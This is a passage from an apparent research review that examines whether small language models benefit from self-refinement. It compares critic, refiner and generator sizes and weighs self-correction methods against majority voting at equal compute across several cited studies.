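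Entrospect replaces part of the model's judgement with a calculation from its probabilities. With this method, the same small models that lost accuracy with Self-Refine beat chain of thought by 2 to 7 points. A minimum ability estimated from Self-Refine would therefore have been wrong for Entrospect. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation has a weakness, because a model can be very confident about a wrong answer.

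Some of Self-Refine's losses may have had little to do with reasoning. In an extra test on 100 GPQA questions, it got 0, 7, 10 and 7 right with the four models. Guessing among the usual four options would get about 25 right, and even Entrospect's best score was 24. Unless the researchers removed the options, scores this low suggest that many answers were in a format that could not be parsed for marking.

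In *SIEVE*, Kim (2026) tested six newer instruction-tuned models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 2 to 31 billion parameters. Asking a model to check its own work did not raise accuracy on GSM8K for any of them. Qwen3.5-4B lost 15.5 points, while the smaller drops for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B could be due to chance. The Gemma models scored higher on HumanEval, but those gains were also within the margin of error.

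The large loss at 4 billion parameters is what one would expect if a model that small falls below the minimum ability. The lack of any gain at 31 billion is harder to interpret, because GSM8K is easy for current models and the larger ones probably had few errors left to fix.

Kim also had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, check the answers. It rejected between 0% and 14.4% of the right answers on GSM8K, depending on which model had written them, and accepted up to 89.5% of the wrong answers from Gemma models. Suppose a small model is 95% accurate and the verifier makes both kinds of error at these highest rates, though the two rates may come from different models. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier would flag 137 right ones and only 5 wrong ones. If the small model then corrected all 5 wrong answers but spoiled more than 5 of the right ones, its accuracy would fall.

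Kim concludes that the reliability of self-verification is "not a simple function of scale". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Self-verification improved with size within the Qwen family, but size alone did not explain the differences across all the models tested.

### A threshold inferred from the lowest scores

*Agent4RE* (Tang, Li and Runkler, 2026) makes the most explicit recent claim that self-refinement needs a minimum model capacity. In its system, several agents write a requirements specification, the document that sets out what a piece of software must do. One version of the system then criticises and rewrites its draft. Tang and colleagues ran the system with eight models on 50 projects and compared the results with specifications written by human engineers. They infer the minimum from the lowest score among the eight models, which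 fell with refinement on two measures of similarity to the human text.

Two of the small models, Ministral3-8B and Qwen3-8B, fell below the earlier minimum on both METEOR, which measures overlap in wording, and Sentence-BERT, which measures similarity in meaning. On METEOR, Ministral3-8B fell from 0.090 to 0.072 and Qwen3-8B from 0.100 to 0.081. Gemma4-4B, the smallest of the open models, scored the same on both measures with and without refinement, which is not what we would expect if self-refinement required a minimum capacity. Three software engineers rated Ministral3-8B's specifications slightly higher after refinement (2.34 out of 4, up from 2.24) and Qwen3-8B's slightly lower (2.31, down from 2.36). On Sentence-BERT, each of the four large models lost more than any of the four small ones, which by the same reasoning would imply a maximum capacity for self-refinement.

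The engineers' ratings are better evidence and, taken at face value, show a small benefit from refinement for large models and almost none for small ones. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash gained 0.21 points on average, compared with 0.04 for the four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues give no margin of error for these ratings. The comparison also includes no models between the two groups in size, so it can't show where the benefit begins or how suddenly.

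The small models were also less consistent about when to stop the interview, in which one agent questions another about the project until it has enough material to write the draft. The large models took about 2.5 rounds with little variation, while Gemma4-4B sometimes took as many as seven and still produced some of the worst specifications.

### The accuracy–correction paradox

The results in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* seem to show the opposite. On a harder selection of GSM8K problems, GPT-3.5 repaired 45 of its 168 errors (27%, 95% CI 20% to 34%), while the more accurate DeepSeek model repaired 5 of 30 (17%, 95% CI 6% to 35%). The paper calls this the accuracy–correction paradox. However, the confidence intervals overlap, and three more repairs by DeepSeek would have made the two rates about equal.

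The paper's explanation, the *error depth hypothesis*, is that weak models make many shallow errors, such as slips in arithmetic, which they can fix by checking their work. Strong models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem. As evidence, the paper reports that calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek's.

The third model in the experiment, Claude 3 Haiku, doesn't fit this explanation well. Calculation errors made up only 37% of its mistakes, yet it repaired a slightly larger share of its errors than GPT-3.5 did. The classification is also doubtful, because each model labelled its own errors, and GPT-3.5 and Claude differed greatly in how well they noticed their errors. DeepSeek's percentages don't fit a total of 30 errors, so the paper apparently classified only some of them. The paper also doesn't report separate repair rates for shallow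 and deep errors within one model, which would allow a direct test.

The models differ more clearly after three rounds of reflection, when GPT-3.5 had repaired 67.9% of its errors, Claude 60.8% and DeepSeek 20.0%. But if each round were an independent attempt with the single-round success rate, three rounds would repair about 61%, 64% and 42%. The two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Claude, therefore did roughly as well as one would expect from trying again. DeepSeek did worse than that, probably because it would nearly always fail on the few problems it got wrong. That would explain its result even if all three models made the same kinds of errors.

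*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, has a similarly ambiguous result. DeepSeek-V3 gained little, and the paper offers its high initial accuracy and the correction already built into its reasoning as reasons. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain found a related problem in frontier models. On 86 competition questions, the models often had a right answer among eight samples but failed to pick it, and this shortfall grew with capability.

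Even if the paradox is real, a higher repair rate does not guarantee a higher net gain, because revision can also damage right answers. The experiment could not measure that damage because it sent only wrong answers for revision. With 500 problems per model, GPT-3.5's 45 repairs added 9 points, and damage to 14% of its right answers would have cancelled that gain. For DeepSeek, whose 5 repairs added 1 point, damage to just over 1% would have been enough. GPT-3.5 still might not have gained overall, since it lost about a point on GSM8K when Huang and colleagues let it revise both right and wrong answers.

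The pattern can also reverse when a model gets information from outside. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that completed tasks by typing commands into a computer and reading the results, in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* They checked each agent's first complete solution against the official tests, then followed what the agent did next. The agents repaired between 24% and 76% of the errors they had detected, and their repair rates had a correlation of 0.98 with their final accuracy.

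That correlation is partly built in, because every successful repair also raises final accuracy. Even so, repair rates varied widely, and more than detection rates, which ran from 49% to 72%. All ten agents improved on their first complete solution, by 15 to 37 points. Some of this improvement probably came from ordinary work on drafts that the agents had never considered finished. But the weakest agents in this group clearly gained from continuing, a better result than most of the small models above achieved without outside feedback.

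### Writing an answer or choosing one

Whether a question comes with answer options also affects how often a model changes its answer. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions with and without options to choose from. The models ranged from SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and had up to five rounds to revise their answers. One set of questions asked what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and the other covered common misconceptions.

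Averaged over the models, written answers improved quickly in the first round or two, then levelled off or got worse as revisions began to replace right answers with wrong ones. When choosing from options, the models kept nearly all their right answers but seldom corrected a wrong one, so both the damage rate and the repair rate in the gain formula were lower. Accuracy was higher with options on the pronoun questions but lower with them on the misconceptions.

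Rahmani and colleagues suggest that small models are more reliable on multiple-choice questions because the options leave less room to drift from the question. If so, a small model could appear to fall below a minimum level on written answers but seem unharmed by the method, though not much improved, on multiple-choice questions.

### What changes along with size

Comparing models of different sizes cannot isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in training, age and initial accuracy. DeepSeek and GPT-3.5, for example, differ in all three. In Agent4RE, the large models were all paid services from OpenAI and Google, while the small ones were open models run on a laptop. Even within one model family, the larger model normally starts with higher accuracy, which changes how many errors it can repair and how hard they are.

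Song and colleagues' results allow a partial check because four of their models happened to have almost the same accuracy on GSM8K. The last three columns give the generation–verification gap in points.

| Model | Accuracy | Scores out of ten | Yes-or-no verdicts | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 50.2% | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 49.3% | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
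| Llama-2 70B | 48.4% | 3.4 | 4.0 | 5.7 |

With verdicts and tournaments, the gap grows steadily with size even though the models start from the same accuracy. Newer training can't explain this, because the 70-billion-parameter model is the oldest of the four. But with scores out of ten, the smallest model did better than the two middle-sized ones. Something that comes with size may help a model judge its own answers, by an amount that depends on how it has to express the judgement. Four models are too few to identify what helps. That would take a series of models of different sizes trained on the same data, tested on questions that each gets right equally often.

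## Experiments that change one stage of the loop at a time

A small model may gain nothing from self-refinement because it is bad at finding its errors, or because it finds them but spoils the answer while trying to fix them. When we test a whole model, we can't tell which failure occurred, because the same model does both jobs. Madaan and colleagues' test with Vicuna had the same limitation, because ChatGPT took over both criticism and revision. Several newer experiments change one stage and leave the others alone.

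### Three stages and ten models

Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, tested a loop with a generator, a critic and a refiner, which revised each answer once. They varied the size of the model in one stage and used the largest model from the same family in the other two. They used six Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and four Gemma 3 models (1, 4, 12 and 27 billion).

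The models planned a day of meetings, summarised news articles, solved logic puzzles, made programs run faster and wrote the missing sentence of a story. Each task had 500 examples, except the logic puzzles, which had 320. The table shows the difference between the best and worst scores when only the size of the model at one stage changes, with Qwen3 first and Gemma 3 second. The differences are in percentage points, except for the story task, where they are in points on GPT-4's ratings.

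| Task | Generator varies | Critic varies | Refiner varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting plans | 16.0 / 24.0 | 9.0 / 8.0 | 32.0 / 34.0 |
| News summaries | 10.0 / 25.1 | 8.0 / 6.3 | 23.4 / 16.8 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 / 27.6 | 3.9 / 5.8 | 13.4 / 17.5 |
| Faster programs | 28.0 / 37.5 | 4.0 / 5.0 | 50.0 / 17.0 |
| Story sentences | 2.8 / 2.5 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 5.6 / 4.4 |

Refiner size mattered most on all five tasks for Qwen3, but for Gemma 3 generator size mattered more than refiner size on summaries, puzzles and programs. Critic size mattered least on every task, though with Qwen3 it still made a difference of 9 points on meeting plans, compared with 16 for generator size.

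The refiner matters partly because it reads the question and writes the final answer. A 32B refiner can therefore solve the problem again, and a 0.6B refiner can throw away a good draft. But the choice of generator still made a difference with a strong refiner, so the refiner did not simply replace the draft.

With a 32B generator and critic, refinement lowered the score below that of the original drafts in 12 of the 30 combinations of task and refiner size. The 0.6B refiner lowered it on all five tasks, while no refiner above 8B lowered it on any. Refinement lowered the score in 9 combinations with a 14B generator and critic, and in 8 with an 8B generator and critic. An 8B refiner lowered the score on at least one task when a 32B model had written the drafts, but on none when a 14B or 8B model had. The ability a refiner needs therefore seems to depend on the quality of the draft, since a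 better draft has fewer errors to fix and more correct material that a refiner can damage.

The experiment provides limited evidence about small models working alone, because the smallest refiners always revised drafts by a model with at least 8 billion parameters. A 0.6B model's own drafts would have been much worse, and perhaps easier to improve, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether it could revise them. The closest test used Qwen3-8B in all three stages, and its revised answers scored at least as high as its first answers on all five tasks. Yan and colleagues, by contrast, found that Self-Refine lowered the accuracy of three models of similar size on competition maths.

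The researchers read 50 cases in which the smallest refiner's answer was worse than both the draft and the answer the 32B refiner produced from the same draft and critique. In 41 cases, the critique was not misleading, but the small refiner changed correct parts of the draft while trying to apply the critique. In the other 9, it followed bad advice that the 32B refiner did not follow.

The 41 cases are good evidence that a small model can spoil an answer despite acceptable feedback. They don't show that critics are rarely the cause, because the researchers chose the 50 cases in a way that excluded any critique bad enough to mislead the 32B refiner equally.

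### What a very small critic adds

Even with the 0.6B critic, refiners did better than when they revised the draft without a critique. The gains were about 10 points on meeting plans, 8 on puzzles, 9 to 11 on programs, 5 on summaries and 4 on story sentences, averaged over the different sizes of generator or refiner.

Yang and colleagues take this as proof that the benefit does not come solely from extra computation. But the loop without a critic makes two calls instead of three, so the comparison does not hold computation constant. A fairer control would give the refiner an equally long critique of some other answer. The result for story sentences is also odd, since the 0.6B critic added more than the difference between the best and worst generators. Perhaps a refiner makes answers worse when it revises without guidance, and almost any specific comment keeps it from rewriting at random.

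*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) found a smaller benefit from an explicit critique stage, which raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 65.0% to 67.5% on one set of competition problems and from 44.9% to 47.2% on another. The paper suggests that explicit critique is especially useful for weaker models, though gains this small are weak evidence for that.

### Telling the model what to fix

Another way to separate the two jobs is to give the model criticism and see whether it can use it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this with *RefineBench*, a set of 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, maths and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no requirements, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets all of them.

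The researchers gave 34 models up to four chances to revise their first answer. In one condition, a model had to decide for itself what to change and when to stop. In the other, each revision request listed the requirements the last answer had failed. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed.

| Model | First answer | After revising alone | After being told what to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
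| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 2.6 | 1.6 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |

When the models revised without feedback, 20 lost at most 2.5 points and the other 14 gained at most 2.6. With specific feedback on what to fix, 11 models scored above 90%. So most of the large models could revise well but could not identify what to revise. The smaller models had trouble with both, since many of their answers still failed after four rounds of specific feedback.

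However, there is no sign of a sudden threshold. Among the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the final score with feedback rose from 22.7% at 1.5 billion parameters to 44.8% at 7 billion, 53.2% at 14 billion and 57.6% at 32 billion. Even the smallest model gained 22 points. Lee and colleagues write that small open models can perform neither kind of refinement, but that claim is too strong given these gains.

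The all-or-nothing score also makes the small models look worse. Suppose every checklist has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. Llama 3.1 8B's rise from 1.4% to 30.1% would then correspond to a rise from 65% to 89% of requirements met, and Claude Opus 4.1's final score would correspond to 99.8%. Real requirements are not independent, but a model can act on most of its feedback and still fail most problems.

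Besides pointing out errors, the feedback can reveal part of the answer, because the researchers and several language models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers. It also shows the model what the marker wants, which may be impossible to guess for an essay. In a further test, two models received the whole checklist but had to work out which requirements they had failed. Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.2%, up from 4.6% without the checklist, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8%, up from 31.3%. When the feedback named the failed requirements, they reached 69.7% and 94.7%.

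These two models improved more from knowing the criteria than from being told which ones they had missed. Lee and colleagues reported this test only for these large models, so we don't know whether a small model could check its own work against a list of criteria.

### Critics that invent faults

A critic can also do harm by reporting errors that aren't there. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, from an ICLR 2026 workshop, tested Self-Refine on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The loop did not reliably improve the share of problems solved on the first submission, and often reduced it. Critics described nonexistent flaws in working code, and the model that wrote the code introduced bugs when it tried to fix those flaws.

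This happened even when the critic was the same size as the writer, and smaller critics made it worse. The total cost went up because the loop ran for too many rounds, although the researchers had hoped that small critics would save money.

*Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) shows that the instructions can cause much of the damage in self-refinement. A local model solved 156 of the 164 problems in HumanEval. A second call then required it to rewrite every program, whether or not it had found a bug. It fixed 4 of the 8 wrong programs but broke 51 of the 156 right ones, so accuracy fell from 95.1% to 66.5%. The model had looked incapable of self-refinement largely because the loop gave it no way to leave working code alone. The paper's remedy was to let the model reply "CORRECT" and to keep the original program when it did.

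### Is it harder to find errors or to fix them?

Language models are usually thought to struggle to find their errors but to be able to fix an error once they know where it is. Much of the support for this view comes from Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They asked five models to find the first wrong step in solutions to simple puzzles, such as sorting words or tracking objects that people swap. GPT-4 did best but was right only 52.9% of the time.

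They then gave PaLM 2, the model that had written the solutions, the true location of each error. It rewrote that step, trying up to eight times to produce something different, and continued from there. Depending on the task, this repaired 18% to 44% of the wrong answers and damaged 0% to 11% of the right ones. Rewriting from a random step instead repaired only 5% to 22% and damaged 7% to 16%.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024. They also found wide agreement that models can revise well with reliable feedback, but little good evidence that models can produce such feedback themselves. The exceptions were tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where a model can check one name at a time.

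Yang and colleagues found that a larger critic helped only a little, and that the refiner's size usually mattered much more. If finding errors were the bottleneck, a larger critic should have helped a great deal.

Part of the conflict comes from two meanings of "fixing". PaLM 2 kept every step before the error and had to replace only the rest. A refiner in a self-refinement loop rewrites the whole answer from a written comment and can break any part of it. A model could do well at the first job and badly at the second. But even the first was hard for PaLM 2, which left more than half of its wrong answers uncorrected on every task despite being given the exact location of the error.

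Models can fail to fix an error even when they have been told about it. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, told five models whether their answers to four-option maths questions were right or wrong. Ruling out the first choice and guessing among the other three would correct 33% of errors. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only about 17%, GPT-4o did no better than guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 corrected 37% and 41%. All five kept at least 97% of their right answers.

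The two weakest models presumably repeated their first choice or picked another tempting wrong option. Neither is small, so this kind of failure isn't limited to small models. Even without the hint, all five models revised wrong answers at least three times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect errors, but their accuracy hardly changed.

More precise information about an error may help only a little. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini corrected 16.9% of its wrong answers when told only that they were wrong, and 19% to 20% when a detector also marked the suspicious parts. The detector was imperfect, so more accurate marking might have helped more.

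Bad hints can make models repair fewer errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* gave models their own guesses about where the error was. GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5%, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 29.1% to 12.8%. The paper concludes that the hints hurt all three models, but in its results DeepSeek repaired 8 of 30 errors with the hints and 5 without them.

The ability to find errors depends on size. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave newer models the puzzles from Tyen and colleagues. Across the five kinds of puzzle, the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs averaged 27% at 1.5 billion parameters, 43% at 7 billion, 54% at 14 billion and 56% at 32 billion. GPT-4 averaged 40% and OpenAI's o3 averaged 84%. So a 7B model can now find errors about as well as GPT-4 did in 2023, but a 1.5B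 model is still much worse.

Tao and colleagues conclude that whether finding or fixing errors is harder depends on the task and model. An earlier study of code repair by Olausson and colleagues also suggests this. According to the summary in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), the study found that poor feedback limited models that repaired their own code, but the largest gains came when a stronger model did the repairs.

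### Why critic size made so little difference

Larger models may be better at finding errors, but larger critics did not raise scores much in the three-stage experiment. Yang and colleagues offer two explanations: the critiques were of similar quality at every critic size, and the refiner did not make full use of the better ones.

They checked the first by rating samples of critiques from the 0.6B and 32B critics on a five-point scale. On logic puzzles, 64% of the 0.6B critic's comments and 70% of the 32B critic's were not misleading. Scoring close to the 32B critic is hardly a success, because even that critic gave misleading advice about 30% of the time. The percentages also group complete critiques with vague but harmless ones. In one example, both critics flagged a planned meeting as too short, but only the 32B critic flagged another as being at an impossible time, and both critiques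 count as not misleading.

The second explanation is plausible because the comparison of critic sizes used only refivers of at least 8 billion parameters. A strong refiner can ignore bad critiques, as the 32B model did in the 9 cases above, and can detect errors that the critic missed. Critic size might matter more with a weak refiner. The researchers ran the 0.6B refiner with both the smallest and the largest critic, but they report its results with the smallest critic only as part of an average.

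The 700-token limit on each stage's output may also have held back the larger critics, because it leaves little room for a long chain of thought. Results from von Recum and colleagues suggest that this could matter a lot on some tasks. They tested two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of them trained to reason at length. That version scored 50.8% at finding errors in word sorting, compared with 2.8% for the other, but the two scored about the same on arithmetic.

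The prompts could also have made the critics more alike. Each contained a worked example, which helps a small model with the format but also gives every model the same critique to imitate. The example for speeding up programs criticises the new program for repeatedly scanning a list, a flaw in the original program that the new one had already fixed. A critic of any size that copied this pattern would give useless advice, and critic size mattered very little on this task.

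Some of the tasks may not need a good critic. News summaries are scored on how many of the article's main points they include, so a critic can help just by asking for more detail. Meeting plans and logic puzzles can be checked one rule at a time, like the exceptions Kamoi and colleagues describe. But the 32B critic made many misleading comments on the puzzles, so the puzzles were not easy to check in practice, and this explanation accounts for only part of the result.

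The design of the loop probably matters most. This loop always ran for one round and always sent the draft to the refiner, and the critiques in the critic's worked examples all pointed out a problem. The critic had no direct control over which answers the loop revised, so the loop made little use of the critic's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. That ability is most valuable when the critic can stop a revision. The loop used on LiveCodeBench could run for many rounds, so a critic that kept reporting bugs that weren't there could send working code back repeatedly.

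## Reflection against repeated sampling at equal cost

Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism calls the model seven times. If the final answer is better than the first, the criticism may have helped, but a vote over seven independent answers would usually beat the first answer too. A fair comparison therefore lets repeated sampling generate as many tokens as Self-Refine. In a rough version of this test by Huang and colleagues, debate did not beat repeated sampling.

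Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) extended the argument to a family of methods in *Reasoning in Token Economies*. They allowed up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question and tested models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Voting matched or beat debate and Reflexion on all five of their main benchmarks. One likely reason is that copies of a model in a debate read each other's answers, and those answers became less varied with every round, so each extra call added less.

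The exception was Tree of Thoughts, in which a model proposes partial solutions, rates them and continues from the best. On Game of 24, a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers, it beat voting by a wide margin when the model was GPT-4 but did much worse than voting when the model was GPT-3.5. This fits the idea that the method requires a minimum ability, but two models and one puzzle can't show what that minimum is.

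Mirzaei (2026) points out in *Sample More, Reflect Less* that the 2024 study used only 100 questions per benchmark, gave no margins of error and tested no model below 7 billion parameters.

### Seven methods on small models

Mirzaei repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The study tested seven methods: a single chain of thought, a prompt that asks for a plan first, Self-Refine, two versions of Reflexion, debate between three copies of the model, and best-of-8, in which the model picks one of its own eight answers. Mirzaei tested only four of these on the 7B model, which makes 36 comparisons across models, methods and datasets.

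Each model also wrote 16 independent chains per question. Mirzaei drew smaller sets from these 16 to calculate the accuracy of voting at almost any number of tokens, then compared each method with voting that used the same number. With the 1.5B model on GSM8K, for example, Self-Refine used 1,784 tokens per question, about as many as six chains, and scored 72.0%. Voting with that many tokens scored 78.3%.

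No method was reliably better than voting at equal cost. In ten of the 36 comparisons the method was reliably worse, and in all ten the model had to inspect its own output. The count of ten is corrected for testing several methods on the same model and benchmark, and a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons leaves only two. The experiment could typically detect differences of about five or six points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

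| Model and benchmark | One chain of thought | Self-Refine | Voting at Self-Refine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

In five of the six rows, Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single chain of thought, although it used about five or six times as many tokens. Either the models left most answers unchanged, or they corrected as many as they spoiled. Self-Refine therefore did little harm to accuracy, but it fell behind voting, which gained more from the same number of tokens. At 7B, it still trailed voting by 3.6 and 6.3 points.

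The same small models gained a lot from voting. With 16 chains, the 1.5B model rose from 70.1% to 80.9% on GSM8K and from 44.1% to 55.8% on MATH-500. A model can therefore be capable enough to benefit from extra computation and still gain nothing from criticising itself. Voting could help because this model already produced correct answers fairly often.

Some of the MATH-500 gap may come from a limit of 1,024 tokens per call, which cut off long solutions. Voting can still succeed when some of its chains don't finish, but a method that produces only one final answer fails if that answer is cut off. On the questions that every method finished, Self-Refine's deficit at 7B shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. On GSM8K, however, the marking program could read every answer, and Self-Refine still trailed voting at all three sizes.

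Reflexion retries only when the model judges its answer to be wrong. The 1.5B model approved its answer to all 300 questions, so $T$ and $F$ in the gain formula were both zero. Reflexion therefore ran as a single chain of thought, and its respectable score for the cost is not evidence about reflection. The 3B model retried on 23% of the GSM8K questions and 69% of the MATH-500 questions.

Mirzaei then forced three rounds of reflection and retrying on every question. This version scored 4.2 to 10.1 points below equal-cost voting, with the largest gap for the 7B model on MATH-500. Mirzaei designed the forced version, so it tests the idea of reflecting and retrying, not Reflexion as Shinn and colleagues described it.

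### Picking an answer or counting votes

Best-of-8 allows a cleaner test because a vote can use the same eight answers, so the only difference is whether the model picks the winner or a program chooses the most common answer. The last column of the table covers the questions where the model's pick differed from the vote and exactly one of them was right. Its counts are calculated from Mirzaei's percentages.

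| Model and benchmark | One sample | Model picks from eight | Vote over the same eight | Model right when they differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.1% | 71.3% | 79.3% | 2 of 16 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 44.1% | 46.7% | 58.0% | 2 of 21 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.4% | 84.0% | 89.3% | 3 of 14 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 55.7% | 52.0% | 69.3% | 1 of 28 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.1% | 90.7% | 92.7% | 1 of 5 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 67.9% | 71.3% | 72.7% | 2 of 6 |

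Counting answers beat letting the 1.5B model choose by 8.0 and 11.3 points. The model picked the first answer on the list about three-quarters of the time, so it was hardly comparing them, and its picks were only slightly better than a single sample. It had generated enough right answers to reach 79% and 58% if it had always chosen correctly, but it lost most of that gain through poor choices.

At 7B, voting led by 2.0 and 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Mirzaei attributes the small gap to the larger model mostly agreeing with the vote. It chose a different answer on 8 GSM8K questions and 24 MATH-500 questions, compared with 30 and 55 for the 1.5B model, and those answers were still usually wrong. Mirzaei therefore sees no sign that untrained models would overtake voting at larger sizes.

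That prediction rests on very few cases. The 7B model was right in 3 of the 11 disagreements in the table and the smaller models in 8 of 79, which is too few to tell whether the 7B model judges better. On the 109 MATH-500 questions that every method finished, the 7B model's picks beat voting at equal cost by a statistically significant 2.7 points, but this subset leaves out many of the hardest questions. The prompt also showed all eight solutions at once and asked for a number, and a small model might judge better if it scored them one at a time.

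For this way of choosing, something like a minimum ability appears between 3B and 7B parameters. Models below it do clearly worse than a simple count, and models above it roughly match the count.

### A gain of almost 29 points

*Refining Over Resampling* reports a result that seems to contradict all this. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 26.2% with one answer and 29.4% with a vote over eight. When it refined each of the eight answers before the vote, it scored 58.0%. On the same benchmark, refining before the vote added much less for three larger models: 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 6.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and 6.6 for Ministral 8B.

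The two methods differ greatly in cost. Each refinement round has three calls, in which the model continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it and corrects it. Eight answers with four rounds each take

$$8 + 8 \times 4 \times 3 = 104$$

calls, against 8 for voting. The paper acknowledges that this is not an equal-budget comparison.

It does report accuracy gained per unit of extra computation. With refinement, the 1.5B model gained 17.1 points over eight-sample voting per thousand trillion extra operations, averaged over five benchmarks, while the larger models gained 1.4 to 3.4. These figures don't show that refinement was the best use of the computation, since any method that raises accuracy by using more computation, including a vote over more samples, gets a positive score. They also favour small models, whose tokens take fewer operations. The 1.5B model's average gain was about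 two to three times as large as the others', but its gain per extra operation was five to twelve times as large.

The starting accuracy in *Refining Over Resampling* is also surprisingly low. Mirzaei's 1.5B model scored 44.1% with one sample and 58.0% with a vote over eight, on 150 of the 500 MATH-500 questions. Plain voting with 8 calls therefore reached the score that *Refining Over Resampling* reached with 104. Mirzaei's use of fewer questions is unlikely to explain the 29-point difference between the two eight-sample votes.

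A different version of the model might explain the difference in results. Mirzaei used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was further trained to follow instructions. *Refining Over Resampling* lists its model only as Qwen2.5-1.5B, which could mean the base version, though this is only an inference from the name. Repeated prompts could help a base model a great deal, partly by getting it to put its answers in a format the marking program can read.

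The separate critique added only 2.4 of the 28.6 points gained over voting. Without it, the loop of rewriting and correcting still reached 55.6%. For some models and rounds, individual corrections spoiled more answers than they fixed, and the final vote had to filter out the errors. These results are good evidence that the model could improve its answers through many rewrites, but not that it was a good critic.

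### The same idea with equal compute

Several of the same researchers later ran an equal-compute test in *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026). A model revises each answer until a revision reproduces it word for word, then starts a fresh answer with the remaining compute. At the end, a vote determines the final answer. The researchers counted all the computation, including reading prompts.

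With Qwen2.5-Math-7B at the largest budget, this revision procedure matched plain voting on three of five competition-maths benchmarks and trailed it by up to 7.3 points on the other two, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025. In *Refining Over Resampling*, revision with the same model had beaten an eight-sample vote on OlympiadBench by 7.7 points. The revision procedures differ, but the reversal suggests that much of the earlier lead came from extra computation.

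Revising the first four answers added at most 2.5 points, while the fresh answers added another 3 to 6. Rewording the revision prompt changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, but a different revision procedure did much worse. Bilal and colleagues had the model review its last solution and continue from it, with some randomness in the output and a prompt that changed each round. This procedure resembles the first stage of the loop in *Refining Over Resampling*, without the separate critique and correction. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 79.3% to 59.0% as the budget grew.

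With Qwen3.5-2B, the smallest model tested, revision scored 15 to 24 points lower than voting on MATH-500 and AMC, another set of competition problems. The revision prompt asked for a complete solution, but the model's revisions were very short and often gave only a final answer. This failure to follow the prompt hurt the model much more than Self-Refine hurt Mirzaei's 1.5B model.

Across models and benchmarks, the method's lead over voting depended on *net repair* (correlation 0.76), which is the number of answers that revision fixed minus the number it made wrong, as a share of all revisions. When net repair was above 0.25%, the method beat voting by an average of 1.3 points. When it was negative, voting won by an average of 8.7 points. Small size was not the only cause of poor results. Voting was better with all five models tested on LiveBench, a set of logic and spatial puzzles, by up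 to 20.4 points.

### A small reasoning model that builds on its last attempt

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Self-Consistency* that a small model could beat voting. They ran Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode, where it writes a long chain of thought before each solution. After its first attempt, the model solved the problem again with its previous solution in view, and repeated this up to ten times. They took its last answer as final, without a vote.

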